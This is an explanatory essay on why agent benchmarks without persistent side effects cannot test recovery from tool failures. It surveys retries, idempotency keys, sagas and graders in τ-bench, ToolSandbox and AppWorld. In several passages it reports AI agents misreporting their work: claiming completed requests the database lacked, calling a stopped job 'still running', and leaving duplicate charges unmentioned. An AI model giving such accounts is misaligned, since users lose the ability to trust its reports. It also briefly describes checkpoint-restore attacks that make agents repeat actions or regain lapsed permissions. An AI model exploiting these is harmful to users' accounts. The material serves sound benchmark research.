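# Why agent benchmarks without persistent side effects cannot test recovery, and what a fair benchmark for failure handling would need

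## What does it mean for an agent to recover from a failure?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using software tools, usually over many steps. It can search for flights, pay an invoice, edit a file or delete a row from a database. When a tool fails halfway through a task, the earlier steps may already have had effects, such as taking money from an account or reserving a hotel room. Recovery is roughly what a good agent does next. The word covers several different abilities, and testing one may teach us very little about the others.

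A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that contains the name of a tool and its inputs, such as a flight number and a passenger's name. The software around the model, called the harness, sends this call to the right service and adds the reply, or an error message, to the text the model reads next. These replies and error messages are the model's only evidence about the outside world. The model then writes another call, and the loop continues until the model marks the task as finished or the harness stops it.

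Some calls are reads, which return information and change nothing, like a search for flights on Tuesday. Others are writes, like booking one of those flights. Any change that a call makes outside the agent is called a side effect, even when it is intended, like the booking the traveller asked for.

Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method of scoring. One attempt by one agent at one task is a run (papers also say "trial" or "episode"). A run begins from a fixed starting state, such as a database with forty flights and no bookings, and ends when a grader, usually a program, scores the result. The grader can check what the agent wrote or what changed in the database. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a flight booking to explain the difference in an engineering post on evaluations. The agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but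 the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

### One trip, five endings

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026), which presents a software layer for undoing an agent's earlier steps, gives the example of an agent that has to book a flight, a hotel and a car. The flight and hotel bookings go through, and the traveller pays for both, but then the car booking fails.

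| What the agent does next | Flight bookings | Hotel bookings | Car bookings | What the traveller hears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finds a car at another company | 1 | 1 | 1 | The trip is ready |
| Cancels the flight and the hotel | 0 | 0 | 0 | The trip fell through and nothing is outstanding |
| Stops and reports | 1 | 1 | 0 | Exactly which bookings stand and what is missing |
| Stops without mentioning the bookings | 1 | 1 | 0 | The trip fell through |
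| Sends the flight call again along with the car call, and both succeed | 2 | 1 | 1 | The trip is ready |

The agent that reports the two bookings and the agent that doesn't mention them leave identical databases. Only their messages differ, but the difference matters a lot because a traveller who is told about the bookings knows to cancel the hotel. With the duplicate flight, the closing message is the same as in a successful run, and only the airline's records show the problem.

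Perera and colleagues call an execution reliable if it never leaves unintended side effects, whatever the outcome. The forgotten bookings and the second flight clearly fail that standard. It is less clear whether the agent that stops and reports meets it, because the bookings still stand. Whether that ending is good enough depends on what the traveller or the task's author would accept.

### Four abilities that share a name

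Retrying means sending the same call again. It is the right response to a temporary fault, such as an overloaded car-rental server, but a waste of time if the company has no cars.

An agent can recover by finding another route to the same goal. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of recovery. Its agents search for useful functions among more than four thousand, and some functions suddenly become unavailable. Every task remains solvable, so an ideal agent would do just as well with the failures as without them. In the trip example, an agent recovers this way by going to another car company.

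When the agent cancels the flight and the hotel, it undoes its earlier work and gives up on the goal, or at least on the current attempt.

Finding out what happened is less visible, and it often has to come before the other three. An agent that does not know whether the car booking went through cannot sensibly retry, replace or cancel it.

Papers differ on how much of this they count as recovery. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a coding scheme that credits an agent with recovery only if it retries or adopts an alternative in a way that still moves the task forward. In one of its examples, about patient registration in an emergency department, an agent earns credit for taking the patient's name verbally and holding the registration data locally, but not for reassuring the patient about the wait or merely escalating the problem to a human. Cancelling both bookings would presumably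 earn no credit either, even though many travellers would welcome it.

Perera and colleagues chain three of the abilities in their software. It retries first, then looks for an alternative, and rolls back if both fail. This order is natural because it gives up as little as possible at each step. But it is safe only if the failed call had no effect, and an agent often cannot tell whether it did.

A definition of recovery that covers all four abilities has to be based on the end state. An agent has recovered if, after a failure, it reaches the goal or another end state defined as acceptable for the task, and leaves no effect missing, duplicated or stray.

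### Why a timeout settles nothing

Suppose the agent's flight booking call gets no reply and the harness times out after thirty seconds. The request may never have reached the airline, in which case there is no booking. The airline may have made the booking but its reply got lost, which is known as a lost acknowledgement. Or the airline may still be working on the request, and the booking will appear a minute later (a late commit). The agent sees the same timeout message in all three cases.

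*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) describes an agent that sends an update to a support ticket but never receives the response. If the agent tries again, it may apply the update twice. If it assumes success, it may hide an update that never happened. If it stops, nobody knows whether the update went through. If the agent were booking a flight instead, trying again could mean paying a second fare, and wrongly assuming success could mean a missed trip.

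When a result is unclear, an agent can do a read-back, which is a query to check whether the action took effect. For example, after trying to book a flight, the agent can list the traveller's bookings and look for that flight. This requires a tool that can list bookings, and the list has to be up to date.

The other option is to make repetition harmless. An action is idempotent if carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. Cancelling a particular booking is usually idempotent, because after the first cancellation there is nothing left to cancel, but booking a seat is not. Idempotent actions are not necessarily read-only. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), the official list of the request types that web software uses, marks GET, which fetches something, as both "safe" (meaning read-only) and idempotent. It marks DELETE as idempotent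 but not safe, since the first deletion changes something but repeating it does no further harm.

For actions that are not naturally idempotent, services can use an idempotency key. This is a unique label that the caller attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft for a common internet standard, describe how a service should treat one:

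- If the key is new, the service processes the request as usual.
- If the key belongs to a request that it has already completed, it replies accordingly and does not repeat the work.
- If the original request is still in progress, it returns a conflict error.
- If the key arrives with different contents, it rejects the request.

Stripe, PayPal and other payment companies already offer versions of this. The draft is still unfinished, and Jena and colleagues warn that a caller cannot assume that a given server respects the key. Keys can also expire. Each key identifies only a particular request, so if the agent starts the booking over and the harness generates a fresh key for the new flight call, the airline will treat the call as a new order and sell a second ticket.

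A key that works perfectly makes it safe to resend a request or to wait, but something still has to find out whether the action happened. Xu replayed recorded model outputs through a purpose-built runtime (the software that executes an agent's tool calls) and made it crash at chosen points. In one version, the runtime kept its log of actions and the target system still recognised repeated requests, but Xu switched off reconciliation, the step that checks the target after a crash. In 100 trials of this version, the crash came just after the action had taken effect. None produced duplicates, but in all 100 the runtime could not determine whether the action had happened. These trials used one runtime and a small test database, so they show that this uncertainty can remain even when duplicates are prevented, but not how often that happens in practice.

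### Compensation and sagas

If the agent does know that the flight and hotel bookings exist, it may want to undo them. This is easy inside a single database, where a transaction groups several changes so that if one fails, none take effect. But an airline, a hotel and a car company do not share a database, and none of them will lock its records while an agent arranges the rest of a trip.

Database researchers met a version of this problem in the 1980s. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, were concerned with transactions that run for hours or days and block everyone else in the meantime. Their main example happens to be an airline reservation system in which one customer wants several seats. They proposed splitting the long job into a sequence of short transactions, T1 to Tn, and giving each one a compensating transaction that cancels its effect: C1 for T1, C2 for T2, and so on. They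 called such a job a saga. The system guarantees that one of two things happens. Either every step completes,

T1, T2, …, Tn

or the job stops after some step j and the system works backwards through the compensations,

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1.

For the trip, T1 is the flight, T2 the hotel and T3 the car. When T3 fails, the saga runs C2 to cancel the hotel, then C1 to cancel the flight. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this backward recovery. They also describe forward recovery, in which the system finishes the job, when possible, by carrying out the missing steps.

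Compensation is a new action that offsets an old one. Suppose the airline had 80 reservations before the agent's booking. Garcia-Molina and Salem point out that the compensating step cannot simply reset the count to 80, because other customers may have booked or cancelled in the meantime. It has to subtract one from the current count. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a 1990 database paper, makes the general point that compensation guarantees a consistent state, which may differ from the state that would have existed without the original action. The traveller may have been charged a cancellation fee, for instance.

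The details depend heavily on the application. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers, recommends recording how to undo each step as the work proceeds, and notes that the undo steps do not always have to run in exact reverse order. Perera and colleagues pair each tool with its opposite, so that "cancelFlight" goes with "bookFlight". To cancel, the agent also needs the confirmation reference from the airline's reply to the booking. If that reply is lost, the agent may be unable to cancel the booking until it finds the reference some other way.

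Sagas and agents also differ in how they handle compensation, which matters for testing. In the 1987 design, a programmer supplies the compensations and the database system runs them. An agent often chooses its steps as it goes, and Perera and colleagues argue that a developer cannot realistically foresee every path it might take. Without a layer like theirs, the model itself has to detect that a cancellation is needed, find the right tool and cancel the right booking.

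### Which effects can an agent undo?

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for supervising agents that operate ordinary apps, sorts actions into three classes. An action is reversible if the agent can undo it completely, such as ticking a box on an unsubmitted form. It is compensatable if its effect lasts but another action can offset it, such as sending a mistaken notification, which the agent can follow with a cancellation message. It is irreversible if nothing can restore what was there before, such as completing a financial settlement or deleting an account archive. In the trip, choosing a seat on an unsubmitted form is reversible, making a hotel booking with a cancellation fee is compensatable, and paying for a non-refundable ticket is irreversible.

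*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes, adding one for calls with no effect and another for effects that are hard to recover from because a human or an outside process must step in. It counts a restoration as exact only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message fails the last condition if anyone has read it.

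According to draft labels for 536 real agent tools, 203 have some effect, and 115 of those 203 are irreversible. I would not rely on the exact share, because Sufi's own AI-assisted review of a sample matched the draft label for only 75 of 148 tools. In most of the mismatches, though, the review put the tool in a more severe class.

The exact share is uncertain.

Undoing an action can also cause damage. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file and another writer then edited a separate paragraph. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the other writer's work in all four test files, while a merge that removed only the agent's edit kept it in all four. Similarly, deleting a database table that the agent had created made the database look just as it had before the agent acted, but it also deleted a row that someone had since added to the table.

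### What "persistent" means

Some researchers use "persistent" to describe what an agent carries from one session to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that keep memories, permissions and open commitments over weeks, and contrasts them with episodic agents, which start each task afresh.

A persistent side effect is a change to the environment that lasts for the rest of the run unless something reverses it. It can show up in the results of later calls, and the grader can detect it. If the agent books a seat at its third step, a search at its ninth step shows one seat fewer, and the grader finds the booking at the end. An agent can cause such effects without any memory of earlier tasks.

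A benchmark can wipe its database after every run and still have persistent side effects, as long as the agent cannot do the wiping. It more or less has to wipe the database, because each run needs the same starting state. Yang and colleagues keep the power to reset databases in separate testing software that the agent cannot reach. If the agent could reset the database itself, it could erase the second flight for free, which no airline would allow.

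## Why can a benchmark of read-only calls not test recovery?

A benchmark is read-only if its tools return information and change nothing. Suppose the travel agent from the earlier example can search for flights, look up hotel prices and compare car companies, but has no booking tools. Its tools can still fail, and the benchmark's designer can make them fail at a chosen point, which is known as fault injection. No matter how the agent responds, the database is unchanged at the end of the run.

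### The argument from unchanged state

A read leaves the environment's state unchanged. If every available call is a read, the environment stays in its starting state no matter how many calls an agent makes, in what order, or whether they succeed, fail or time out. A grader that scores the final state must therefore give every agent the same score. Scoring the whole history of states does not help, because the history is just the starting state repeated.

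So a read-only benchmark has to score something else, usually the agent's final answer. Answers differ between agents and may well get worse when tools fail, but recovery also requires that the agent leave no effect missing, duplicated or stray. When all calls are read-only, every agent meets that requirement, even one that ignores it.

Resending a read-only call is harmless too. In the web standard *RFC 10008*, Reschke, Snell and Bishop define a read-only request type called QUERY, which software can repeat automatically "without concern for partial state changes". An agent can therefore retry such a call until it works and lose only time and computing.

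Timeouts are also simple to handle when calls are read-only. When a search times out, the agent knows as little about what happened as it does when a booking call times out, but it can safely search again whatever the cause. Since there is nothing to check or undo, the benchmark can test only retrying and finding another route, two of the four abilities called recovery.

### Blind retry against check-then-retry

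This hides differences in how agents handle a timeout, for example. A "blind retry" agent sends the same call again, while a "check-then-retry" agent first reads back the state and resends the call only if the action has not taken effect. Suppose each agent gets 100 tasks that need one successful call each, and in every task the first attempt times out and later calls work.

If the tasks are flight searches, both agents complete all 100. The careful agent has nothing useful to check, but if it checks anyway, it needs three calls per task instead of two. A benchmark that rewards efficiency would then rank it below the careless agent.

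Now let the tasks be flight bookings, and let q be the share of timeouts that occur after the airline has already made the booking. Blind retry books a second seat in that share of tasks, so it ends with exactly one booking in a share 1 − q. Check-then-retry never books twice, provided that an immediate check shows the booking. With q = 0.3, the results are:

| | Blind retry | Check-then-retry |
| --- | --- | --- |
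| Searches completed, out of 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Calls used for the searches | 200 | 300 |
| Tasks ending with exactly one booking, out of 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Tasks ending with two bookings, out of 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Calls used for the bookings | 200 | 270 |

The difference in success rate is q. At q = 0 the two agents tie again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with real agents, whose recovery methods performed about equally well when the failure came before the write. A read-only benchmark behaves as if q were always zero, no matter how many failures its designer injects.

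If the booking appears a minute after the agent has looked for it, an agent that checks before retrying will also book twice. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran scripted versions of blind retry and check-then-retry in LIMBO, a simulation of six online services with a hidden record of every effect. Blind retry caused duplicates only when the original write took effect, and check-then-retry failed only when that write took effect late.

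Li's results for real models suggest that a read-only benchmark would be a poor proxy even for comparing agents, because two models can cope almost equally well with harmless failures and very differently with harmful ones. The closest thing in LIMBO to a failed read is a write that never ran, because resending it does no damage. In those runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 100% of tasks and its much older GPT-4.1 completed 98%. In other runs, the write had taken effect, at least in part, but the model saw only a timeout or an error. There, GPT-6 Astra caused duplicates in 0% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 83%. GPT-4.1 got through only 87% of its planned runs, but the missing ones could not close a gap that wide.

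### What *Hell or High Water* measures

*Hell or High Water*, published in August 2025, shows what a carefully built read-only benchmark can do. Wang and colleagues took the database queries from Spider, a public collection of questions paired with queries that answer them, and turned them into Python functions. One question, for example, asks for the employee numbers and salaries of everyone who reports to a certain manager. One function takes the manager's first name and returns the whole answer. Two smaller functions can be used together instead, one to look up the manager's employee number and the other to list the people who report to that number.

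Wang and colleagues kept only questions that agents could answer by two such routes, which left 413. They then created more questions by swapping in other values, such as another manager's name, for a total of 922. They used 92 to tune their prompts and 830 for the test. The agent has 4,450 functions to choose from, with uninformative names like "function_987", so it has to search for suitable ones and read their documentation.

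When the agent first tries a function that can form part of a correct solution, the test software replaces that function with a version that always returns an error. The error message says that the function is currently unavailable and that the agent should try a different one. There is always another way to reach the answer. At the end, the grader compares the agent's answer with the output of the original database query.

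| Model | Accuracy without failures (%) | Accuracy with failures (%) | Share of accuracy lost (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 38.4 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 38.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3 | 23.3 | 44.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1 | 35.3 | 44.9 |

These models are several generations old, so we cannot infer from the figures how current agents would score. The pattern in the figures still helps explain what the benchmark measures.

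Much of the difficulty lay in finding the right function. In the runs with failures, 53% to 66% of each model's wrong answers came from runs where the search never returned the right function. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the search tool and listed the functions in the prompt. Qwen 2.5 lost very little accuracy when one of three listed functions failed, but its accuracy under failures fell below 40% when the list had 81. Larger models were generally more accurate, but they still lost a good part of that accuracy when functions failed.

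Wang and colleagues also gave some agents only useless functions, to test whether they would detect that the task was impossible. Llama 3.3 gave up fairly readily, but Qwen 2.5 tended to continue until it ran out of turns.

So the benchmark measures whether an agent can find a backup plan and, in this last experiment, whether it can recognise that it has none. Real agents need both abilities, for instance when a car company has no cars left. The benchmark even penalises blind retry, since a disabled function never comes back. But the agent loses only turns, because repeating a read-only call cannot book a second car.

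Some of the functions do write data. The function that handles the second step of a two-step route copies its input into a temporary database table. The table disappears when the function closes its connection, so later calls cannot read it and the grader cannot check it. A test of recovery therefore needs side effects that persist.

Perera and colleagues wanted to test their software for undoing an agent's steps, but decided against using *Hell or High Water* because it contains only queries. They rejected another benchmark, AppWorld, for the same reason, although its tasks do change data. Using only queries isn't a flaw in *Hell or High Water*, since Wang and colleagues set out to study backup plans, but it means the benchmark's scores are not evidence about duplicate payments or forgotten bookings.

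### Tools that only pretend to act

A benchmark can have tools called "book" and "cancel" and still be read-only in practice. Programmers often test software with stubs, stand-ins that return a fixed reply without doing any work. Suppose the stub for cancelling a hotel booking always returns "success". An agent gets this reply whether it cancels the right booking, cancels the wrong one, cancels the same booking twice or makes up a reference number. T(s, a) = s holds for "cancel" too, so the argument from unchanged state still applies.

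The designer can improve on this by logging the calls, so the grader can see whether the agent tried to cancel the hotel and used the right reference. This helps because some agents would not even try. But the stub never rejects a cancellation, so the log cannot show how the agent would react if the hotel refused because the deadline had passed.

Stubs can also mislead a careful agent. Suppose the agent cancels the hotel, gets the reply "success" and then lists the traveller's bookings to make sure. If the listing tool is also a stub, its fixed reply still includes the hotel, so the agent has good reason to think the cancellation failed. It may cancel again or warn the traveller about a problem, while an agent that never checked finishes without trouble. To prevent this, the designer has to make each cancellation change what the listing tool returns, but then the tools share state and are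 no longer stubs.

### When undoing is free and complete

Even real state changes are not enough to test recovery if the agent can reverse them too easily. For example, a benchmark might make bookings persist but give the agent a tool that instantly restores the whole database to its starting state, without penalty. This is a better test than a read-only benchmark, because an agent that retries blindly and never uses the tool will still leave a duplicate booking.

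A crude policy of restoring the database and starting again after any failure now handles almost everything. In the example with 100 bookings, this policy ends with exactly one booking every time, whatever the value of q, as long as no request is still in progress. The agent never has to work out whether the airline received its request, and investigating carefully would not improve its result.

Suppose instead that each booking has its own cancellation tool, which is free, always works and leaves no trace. The agent at least has to find the right booking, but it still doesn't matter when the agent cancels, in what order, or whether it cancels something it will soon need again. With real hotels and airlines it may matter a lot, because the hotel can keep part of the payment and the fare may have gone up by the time the agent rebooks. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent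 later refunds it, since the customer was still charged twice for a while.

Steps can also depend on one another. Perera and colleagues describe a system in which one agent changes a traveller's flight and hotel, and another then charges a change fee. If the hotel change fails and the software restores the original flight, the second agent must not charge the fee. If a benchmark let agents reverse the fee without penalty too, charging it by mistake would not count against them.

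A benchmark where every write comes with a working cancellation tool can even hide a weakness in recovery software. When the software that Perera and colleagues built cannot find a tool that reverses an action, it assumes that the action had no side effects, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The assumption never causes an error in such a benchmark, but it can with real tools. For example, there may be no way to unsend an email, but sending it still had a side effect because somebody received it.

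Agents in everyday use rarely have an easy way to undo their actions. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) reviews public reports on 50 systems: 38 harnesses and runtimes in practical use, and 12 research systems. None of the 38 offers a way to compensate for effects an agent has already had on the outside world. Two of them, Langflow and Letta, clean up after a failed step, but they undo only the framework's own writes. Harnesses mostly try to prevent harm by asking a human for approval or confining the agent to a sandbox, and they can restore local files from saved copies. Only three of the 12 research systems had been evaluated on compensating for outside effects.

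Restoring local files or the agent's memory does not change the airline's database, and it can make matters worse. Ding and colleagues discuss attacks that exploit this gap by getting a system to restore an agent from an earlier checkpoint. The restored agent may repeat an action whose effect has already been used up, or regain a permission that should have lapsed. If an agent pays an invoice and the harness then restores a checkpoint from before the payment, the agent does not remember paying, but the money is gone. A benchmark that resets the agent and the payment account together will never produce this situation.

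### Could a grader read the transcript instead?

A reasonable objection is that a grader could judge recovery from the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote, the calls it made and the replies it got. If good agents check before they retry, the grader could look for that habit there. The tools would not need to change anything, so the designer could use stubs and simulated timeouts, which are safe and easy to build.

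A transcript can show things that the end state does not. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) scores whether a retry was justified separately from what it led to. It counts a retry as justified in two cases: when the service guarantees that repeating the request with the same idempotency key will not create a second effect, or when the evidence rules out both that the original request has taken effect and that it still might. A grader can apply this rule using only what the agent could see at the time.

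In one of their experiments, the model GPT-5.6 Luna faced a timeout with a valid key available, along with an invalid one described as a "Candidate recovery key". In 40 decisions, it reused the valid key 10 times, retried without valid protection 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times. Liu and colleagues then replayed each decision in three simulated worlds that fitted what the model had seen:

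- In one, the original request had failed for good, and the 11 unjustified retries each produced exactly one effect.
- In another, the original request was still in progress, and the same retries produced duplicates.
- In the third, the request had already taken effect but a query did not show it yet, and again they produced duplicates.

A grader that checked only the end state in the first world would have given those 11 retries full marks, even though the transcript shows that they succeeded by luck.

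But the same replays show that a transcript may not reveal how many effects the calls had. The model had seen the same things and made the same decision in all three worlds, but there was one effect in the first and two in the others. A grader can judge the retry unjustified from the transcript alone, but Liu and colleagues needed worlds in which calls have effects to determine whether it caused a duplicate.

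Li tested this directly by making the error messages byte-for-byte identical whether or not the write had taken effect. Across matched pairs of worlds, one with the write and one without, agents took the same first action after the timeout in 87% of cases. Two runs of the same world agreed in 82% of cases, so the agents evidently could not tell whether the write had taken effect. Someone reading the transcript up to that point could not tell either.

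The objection has a further problem if the tools really are read-only. Repeating a read never creates an effect, so an agent that searches again without checking anything is behaving sensibly. We learn little from this about what it would do after a payment timed out, and a grader that took off points for skipping the check would be rewarding pointless checks. If the designer presented the tool as a payment tool, checking would be useful, but the benchmark would then have to keep track of state to answer consistently when the agent checks whether the payment went through.

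Checking before a retry does not guarantee a good result either. In 297 of Li's runs with late commits, the agent resent the write within a minute of the timeout, and 69% of these runs ended with a duplicate. Li attributes this to the agents checking while the original request was still in progress. A grader that looks for checks before retries would have given these agents credit. It would also have marked down an agent that resent the request at once with its original idempotency key, which is safe if the service honours the key.

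For related reasons, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises against requiring agents to follow a particular sequence of steps. Agents often find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee, so grading what the agent produced is usually better. Anthropic recommends reading transcripts, but mainly to find out why a run failed and whether the grader was fair.

Judges can also misread transcripts. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 recorded runs of τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. In some runs, the agent told the customer that it had completed a request when the database showed that it had not. Advani asked five language models to distinguish these false successes from real ones using the transcripts. Each judge's score was the probability that it would find a random false success more suspicious than a random real one,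 so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to trust confident closing messages.

The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models might do better. The transcripts contained more clues than the judges used, because a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. But Advani could train it only on runs whose outcome was already known from the database.

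Sometimes the clue is missing. *RECEIPT* (2026) includes tests in which Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI, launched jobs on a Windows computer in several ways. One job should have run for 100 seconds but stopped after 10 to 14, and the agent reported that the job was "still running". It gave the same answer for another job, launched differently, that ran to completion.

The clearest case is redelivery, in which the network delivers one request to the service twice. The agent makes a single call and receives a normal success message, so it has no reason to check or retry. Its transcript looks just like that of a flawless run. If the request was a payment, the second charge appears only in the payment company's records. In Li's experiments, the six strongest models left duplicates in 74% of the runs with this fault.

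## What do benchmarks that keep state still miss?

Once bookings persist, a grader can detect that the traveller has two flights instead of one. Several well-known benchmarks keep state like this, but most still reveal little about recovery. In some, no tool ever fails after doing its work, and in others the grader checks too little of the state to detect the damage.

### Matching a goal database

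*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates two customer service desks, one for an online shop and one for an airline. A language model plays the customer. The agent gets a document with the company's rules, along with tools for reading and changing the company's database. The shop has 115 tasks and the airline has 50.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. The correct ending is a return of the water bottle, plus messages that contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score of a run is

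r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to a goal database, and r_output is 1 if the agent told the customer everything required. Otherwise they are 0, so a slip in either fails the run.

This works only if each task has a single correct ending. Yao and colleagues wrote the customers' instructions to rule out other endings, then ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo to find remaining ambiguities.

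The comparison is a strict check for duplicates, because booking a second flight makes the database differ from the goal no matter what the agent tells the customer. But the tools in τ-bench never fail on their own. Each is an ordinary Python function with a predictable result, and an error such as "payment not found" means that the agent supplied bad input, so the agent never has to work out whether a booking went through.

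A benchmark that compares only the final databases can also incorrectly score how an agent handles its own mistakes. Suppose the agent changes a customer's address to the wrong one, notices, and changes it back. The final database matches the goal, so the run passes, although a real shop might have posted a parcel in the meantime.

A benchmark that keeps state can also fail an agent that has undone its mistake. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) took the reference solutions of six airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and added a new booking followed by its cancellation. All six runs failed, because the extra booking had already made the database differ from the goal. An agent that cancels a mistaken booking therefore gets the same zero as one that leaves it in place. Whether the first agent deserves full marks is debatable, but a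 test of recovery should at least score the two differently.

### Checking only what matters for the task

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom help desk where the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for the phone's airplane mode. Tasks in τ²-bench can combine several kinds of check, including the goal database and a list of required calls, but the telecom tasks use only assertions. These are conditions that the final state must meet, such as "the customer's service is connected". Assertions suit troubleshooting because many routes can lead to the same repair, but an assertion covers only the condition it names.

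Bellibatlu and colleagues found a tool that adds mobile data to a phone line and bills the customer. Its documentation says that the line must be active, but someone had disabled that check in the code. They took the reference solutions for the 1,120 telecom tasks that use the tool and added a step that suspends the line beforehand and another that resumes it afterwards. All 1,120 runs received full marks, despite the pointless suspension and a charge that the documentation rules out. When they repaired the tool so that it refused suspended lines, all 1,120 failed. None of the original reference solutions suspends the line first, so these results don't measure how often real agents run into the problem.

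The current version, Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, adds banking tasks and live voice calls, and corrects some wrong expected actions in the older tasks. The banking grader checks whether the agent made the right updates to a simulated database. The voice calls include disturbances such as background noise and dropped audio, but these affect the conversation, not the tools. Sierra describes no injected tool failures. To test their compensation software on τ²-bench, Perera and colleagues had to wrap the benchmark's tools in code that made the tools fail.

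### Checking events along the way

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the whole run instead of only its end. It simulates a phone assistant with 34 tools, includes 1,032 test scenarios, and saves a snapshot of the databases at every turn. Each scenario has milestones, which are events that must happen, and some also have minefields, which are events that must not.

In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

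- The setting for cellular service changes to "on".
- The agent looks up the recipient with the right inputs.
- After both of these, the agent calls the messaging tool with the right inputs.
- After that, the message database contains a message with the right phone number and roughly the right text.

The grader finds the turns that best match the milestones in a permitted order and gives each match a similarity between 0 and 1. The score is the average of these, or zero if the agent triggered a minefield.

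τ-bench grades agents by comparing databases, regardless of which searches they made or how the conversation went. Lu and colleagues therefore overstate their criticism that it leaves agents no room to correct errors because it "requires agent action to match a single predetermined sequence". Still, the cancelled bookings that failed in τ²-bench suggest that the criticism is partly right.

In one ToolSandbox task, the agent's first attempt to send a text message raises a connection error, and the agent has to work out that it must turn on cellular service and try again. If the phone is in low battery mode, the agent has to turn that off first. This is a good test of whether an agent can find out why a call failed. But the error is accurate. The message has not been sent, so sending it again is safe.

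An agent that sent the text twice would also satisfy all four milestones as described. A minefield could forbid the second message, but Lu and colleagues mainly use minefields for tasks that the agent cannot complete with the tools it has.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of gap exists. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes a study by Sun that made harmful changes to correct final states in three benchmarks, τ²-bench, ToolSandbox and AppWorld, and then ran the official graders on them. The graders rejected 100 of the 110 altered states. The ten they accepted were all in ToolSandbox and involved changes outside the task.

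### Is AppWorld read-only?

Perera and colleagues call AppWorld read-only, but Li lists it among the benchmarks that grade agents against the state of a simulated world.

Li is right. According to *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models that uses the benchmark, AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and the payment app Venmo, for about 100 fictitious users. Agents write code that calls the apps' functions. Abrich audited 48 AppWorld tasks that change data, three from each of 16 templates. In one, the agent has to send a Venmo request to each coworker who still owes their share of a dinner, and the reference solution creates three new requests in the database.

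Perera and colleagues do not explain why they call AppWorld read-only. They may have meant that it is a simulator, so nothing an agent does there costs real money. But the same is true of τ²-bench, which they used.

AppWorld also tests for unintended changes by checking which database tables changed during the run. In the dinner task, the tests also check that the agent didn't edit or delete any older payment requests, and that each new request matches the share its recipient owes. These tests catch quite a lot of possible damage, but they match requests by recipient and don't count them, so two identical requests to one coworker are treated as one.

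To see how much this matters, Abrich took the reference solution for each of the 48 tasks and repeated its last write:

| Effect of repeating the last write | Templates | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No additional write, and the tests pass | 11 | 33 |
| An additional write, and the tests fail the run | 3 | 9 |
| An additional write, and the tests pass | 2 | 6 |

The two templates in the last row are the dinner task and one about adding songs to a queue. Abrich added one line per template to count the new records. The amended tests rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the six correct runs. The original tests were much better at catching incomplete or incorrect work than duplicates, and rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had planted such errors.

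We can't turn these results into an error rate for AppWorld. Abrich designed the edits after reading the tests, and tried only one kind of unrequested change there, the repeated call. (Abrich also runs a company that makes tools for checking whether automated actions had the intended effect, though the code and evidence are public.)

Agents make this mistake unprompted. Among AppWorld's published baseline runs from 2024, 249 created a payment request, and 29 of those sent the same request twice. In six of the 29, the database ended up with two identical requests. All 29 runs failed, nine at least partly because a test required exactly one new request. Some of AppWorld's tests therefore count records, so the gap in the dinner task looks more like an oversight than a flaw in the whole approach.

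The oversight could still affect training. Three published methods for training agents by reinforcement learning compute rewards from AppWorld's tests, on tasks that include the dinner template. An agent that sends a duplicate request in a dinner task earns the same reward as one that does the task correctly, so the training doesn't discourage duplicates.

Counting records would not test everything recovery requires. Ding and colleagues point out that neither AppWorld nor τ-bench scores whether the agent kept the information needed to reverse an action later. An agent can make an irreversible payment and receive full marks if the payment satisfies the task.

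### Tools that do less than they promise

A benchmark may keep less state than its tools suggest. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared 34 tools that are supposed to change something, drawn from four benchmarks, with their documentation and found confirmed defects in seven.

The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on a simulated system of patient records. When an agent submits a valid change to a record, the software replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully" but never makes the change. The MedAgentBench paper explains this simplification, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. The grader relies on the same success message as evidence. The benchmark's published success rates for changing records therefore measure how often the agent sent the right request.

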